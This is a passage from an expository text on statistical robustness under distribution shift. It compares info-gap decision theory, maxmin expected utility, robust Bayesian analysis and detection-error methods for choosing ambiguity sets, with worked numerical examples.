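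The models and data stayed the same, so the ranking of the two robust networks depended on how heavily the researchers penalized each of the two kinds of change. Liu reports similar reversals for eight open language models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, using a distance that combines the meaning and length of a prompt. Their ranking changed with the two penalties and with the error threshold.

Fixing the distance may not be enough either. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) argue in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that a stability analysis requires a way to specify which parts of the distribution may change. They wanted to test a diagnosis model only against changes in how doctors order tests, but an ordinary covariate shift also changed the patients' ages substantially, so their framework held the ages fixed. The objection about direction therefore applies to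 stability measures as much as to ambiguity sets, but a developer can repeat the analysis under several distances and report where the results disagree.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

Statisticians and engineers had a similar argument about info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty. The decision maker has an estimate û of an unknown quantity u, and a family of nested sets U(α, û) that grow around the estimate as α increases. If r(d, u) is the reward from decision d and r* is the lowest acceptable reward, the robustness of d, as *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* writes it, is

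$$\alpha(d,\hat u) = \max\{\alpha \ge 0 : r(d,u) \ge r^* \text{ for all } u \in U(\alpha,\hat u)\}$$

This has the same structure as the stability measures: it gives the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure.

Sniedovich (2012), in *Fooled by Local Robustness*, objects that such a measure describes only the neighbourhood of the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast, so the truth may lie far from that neighbourhood. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives an example in which the info-gap definition favours a decision that fails over most of the range. To take an invented case, suppose u could be anything from 0 to 100 and the estimate is 50. Plan 1 fails only if u is between 52 and 54, and plan 2 fails whenever u is below 40 or above 60. The robustness of plan 1 is 2 and that of plan 2 is 10, yet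 plan 1 works on 98% of the range and plan 2 on only 20%.

Defenders of info-gap theory reply that the nested sets usually grow without limit, so the analysis is not confined to a neighbourhood. This does not answer the example, because the calculation stops at the first failure and ignores everything beyond it when ranking the plans. Ben-Haim (2012) makes a better argument, that a robust decision is sometimes also likely to succeed. If u is normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 3, plan 2 succeeds with a probability of 99.9% and plan 1 with 84%. If all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely, plan 2 succeeds with a probability of only 20% and plan 1 with 98%. Ben-Haim's reply works when the estimate is informative, but Sniedovich's objection is about cases where it isn't.

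The example with the two plans only partly applies to distribution shift. For a fixed model, risk changes linearly as a target distribution gradually replaces the source. If the risk exceeds the threshold once 10% of the data come from the target, it also exceeds it at 20% and at 100%, so no model behaves like plan 1, which fails at 53 but works at 60. Stability still depends on the nearest failure, though, so a model may have low stability because of a small shift that never happens. This could be why the random forest looked worse than logistic regression and then did equally well.

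Info-gap decision theory also relies on a worst case, although it uses different vocabulary. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, Sniedovich shows that info-gap robustness is a special case of Wald's maximin model, which chooses the decision whose worst outcome is best.

### Sets that represent preferences

In some parts of decision theory, an ambiguity set is not a claim about the world, so there is no true set to find. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; final version 1989) begins with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people are indifferent between the colours but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability fits these choices, because red and black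 would both need a probability below 50% in urn B.

A set of probabilities does fit them. Suppose a person considers every share of black balls from 30% to 70% and judges each bet by its lowest expected value. Either bet on urn B is then worth $30, and either bet on urn A is worth $50. In general, this person prefers option f to option g if

$$\min_{P\in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P\in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]$$

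where u is the utility of an outcome and C is the set of probability distributions.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from conditions on a person's choices. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever urn B contains. Another is that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome never reverses the preference between them. If the choices also meet three other standard conditions, they fit the rule for some u and C. Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove that the choices determine C uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all options.

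A second person might value each bet on urn B at $45, which corresponds to a set from 45% to 55%. Neither person has the wrong set, because each set only describes how that person chooses. Under this interpretation, DRO assumes nothing about the target, so the charge that choosing a set assumes the answer doesn't apply. But DRO then guarantees nothing about the target either. If urn B contains ten black balls, a bet on black is worth $10 on average, not $30. Gilboa and Schmeidler mention a second interpretation, in which C contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem and the rule becomes Wald's. DRO's guarantee requires this second interpretation.

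Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, separate the information a person has from their aversion to imprecision. They point out that the 1989 model does not include this information. In their own model, the person receives the set of distributions that the information allows and selects from it the set to use in the decision. One version shrinks the first set towards its centre by a factor that measures aversion to imprecision. For urn B, the information allows any share of black balls from 0% to 100%, and a factor of 0.4 gives the set from 30% to 70%.

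A DRO radius often reflects both the evidence about possible shifts and the developer's caution, but only the evidence can be right or wrong about the target. If the evidence allows shares from 0% to 100% and the developer uses 30% to 70% to avoid excessive pessimism, the choice may be reasonable, but the certificate no longer covers every shift the evidence allows.

Evidence alone may also fail to select a model. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses the same set of probability distributions to define two standards for choosing one option over another. The choice is "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high as the other's under every distribution in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the other's lowest. When 40-year-olds may make up 20% to 80% of the population, neither model A nor model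 B is at least as good as the other across the whole range. The worst-case rule selects B because it compares only the models' lowest expected utilities, not because the facts about the population favor B.

Robust Bayesian analysis does not take that step. A Bayesian would put a prior probability distribution on the unknown share of 40-year-olds and compare the models' expected errors. A robust Bayesian repeats this for every prior in a class and reports whether the conclusion holds for all of them. If every prior in the class has an average share between 30% and 50%, A is better under all of them. If the averages run from 40% to 70%, the analyst reports that the data and the priors do not determine which model is better. The analyst still has to choose the class, but a reader can see when the answer depends on which prior in it is used.

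### Sets that past data cannot rule out

In *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011), the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use statistical detection theory to choose the size of an ambiguity set, based on how hard its members are to tell apart using the available data. In a common version, the researcher simulates many datasets, each as long as the real one, from both the model in use and a worst-case alternative. The researcher then uses a statistical test to infer which model produced each dataset. The share of wrong inferences is the detection error probability, which is 50% if the models are indistinguishable. The researcher adjusts the size of the set until this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10%.

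Suppose the model describes independent observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the alternative has a different mean. With n observations and a difference of δ between the means, the best test errs with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For n = 100, a detection error probability of 10% corresponds to a difference of about 0.26.

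This gives the radius an interpretation that does not depend on the target, and it suits a model that has been slightly wrong all along. Existing data would probably have exposed a large error, so an undetected one is likely to be small. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish this kind of misspecification from uncertainty about which prior to use for a given family of models.

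The same reasoning does not limit the size of a change that has yet to happen. When the online retailer began its "buy one, get two free" promotion, no amount of earlier data could have revealed the effects, however large they were. If the promotion moved the mean in the example by 1, a test on 100 new observations would miss the change less than once in a million times. More data from before the promotion would even make the set smaller. With 10,000 observations instead of 100, the difference allowed at the same detection error probability falls from 0.26 to 0.026.
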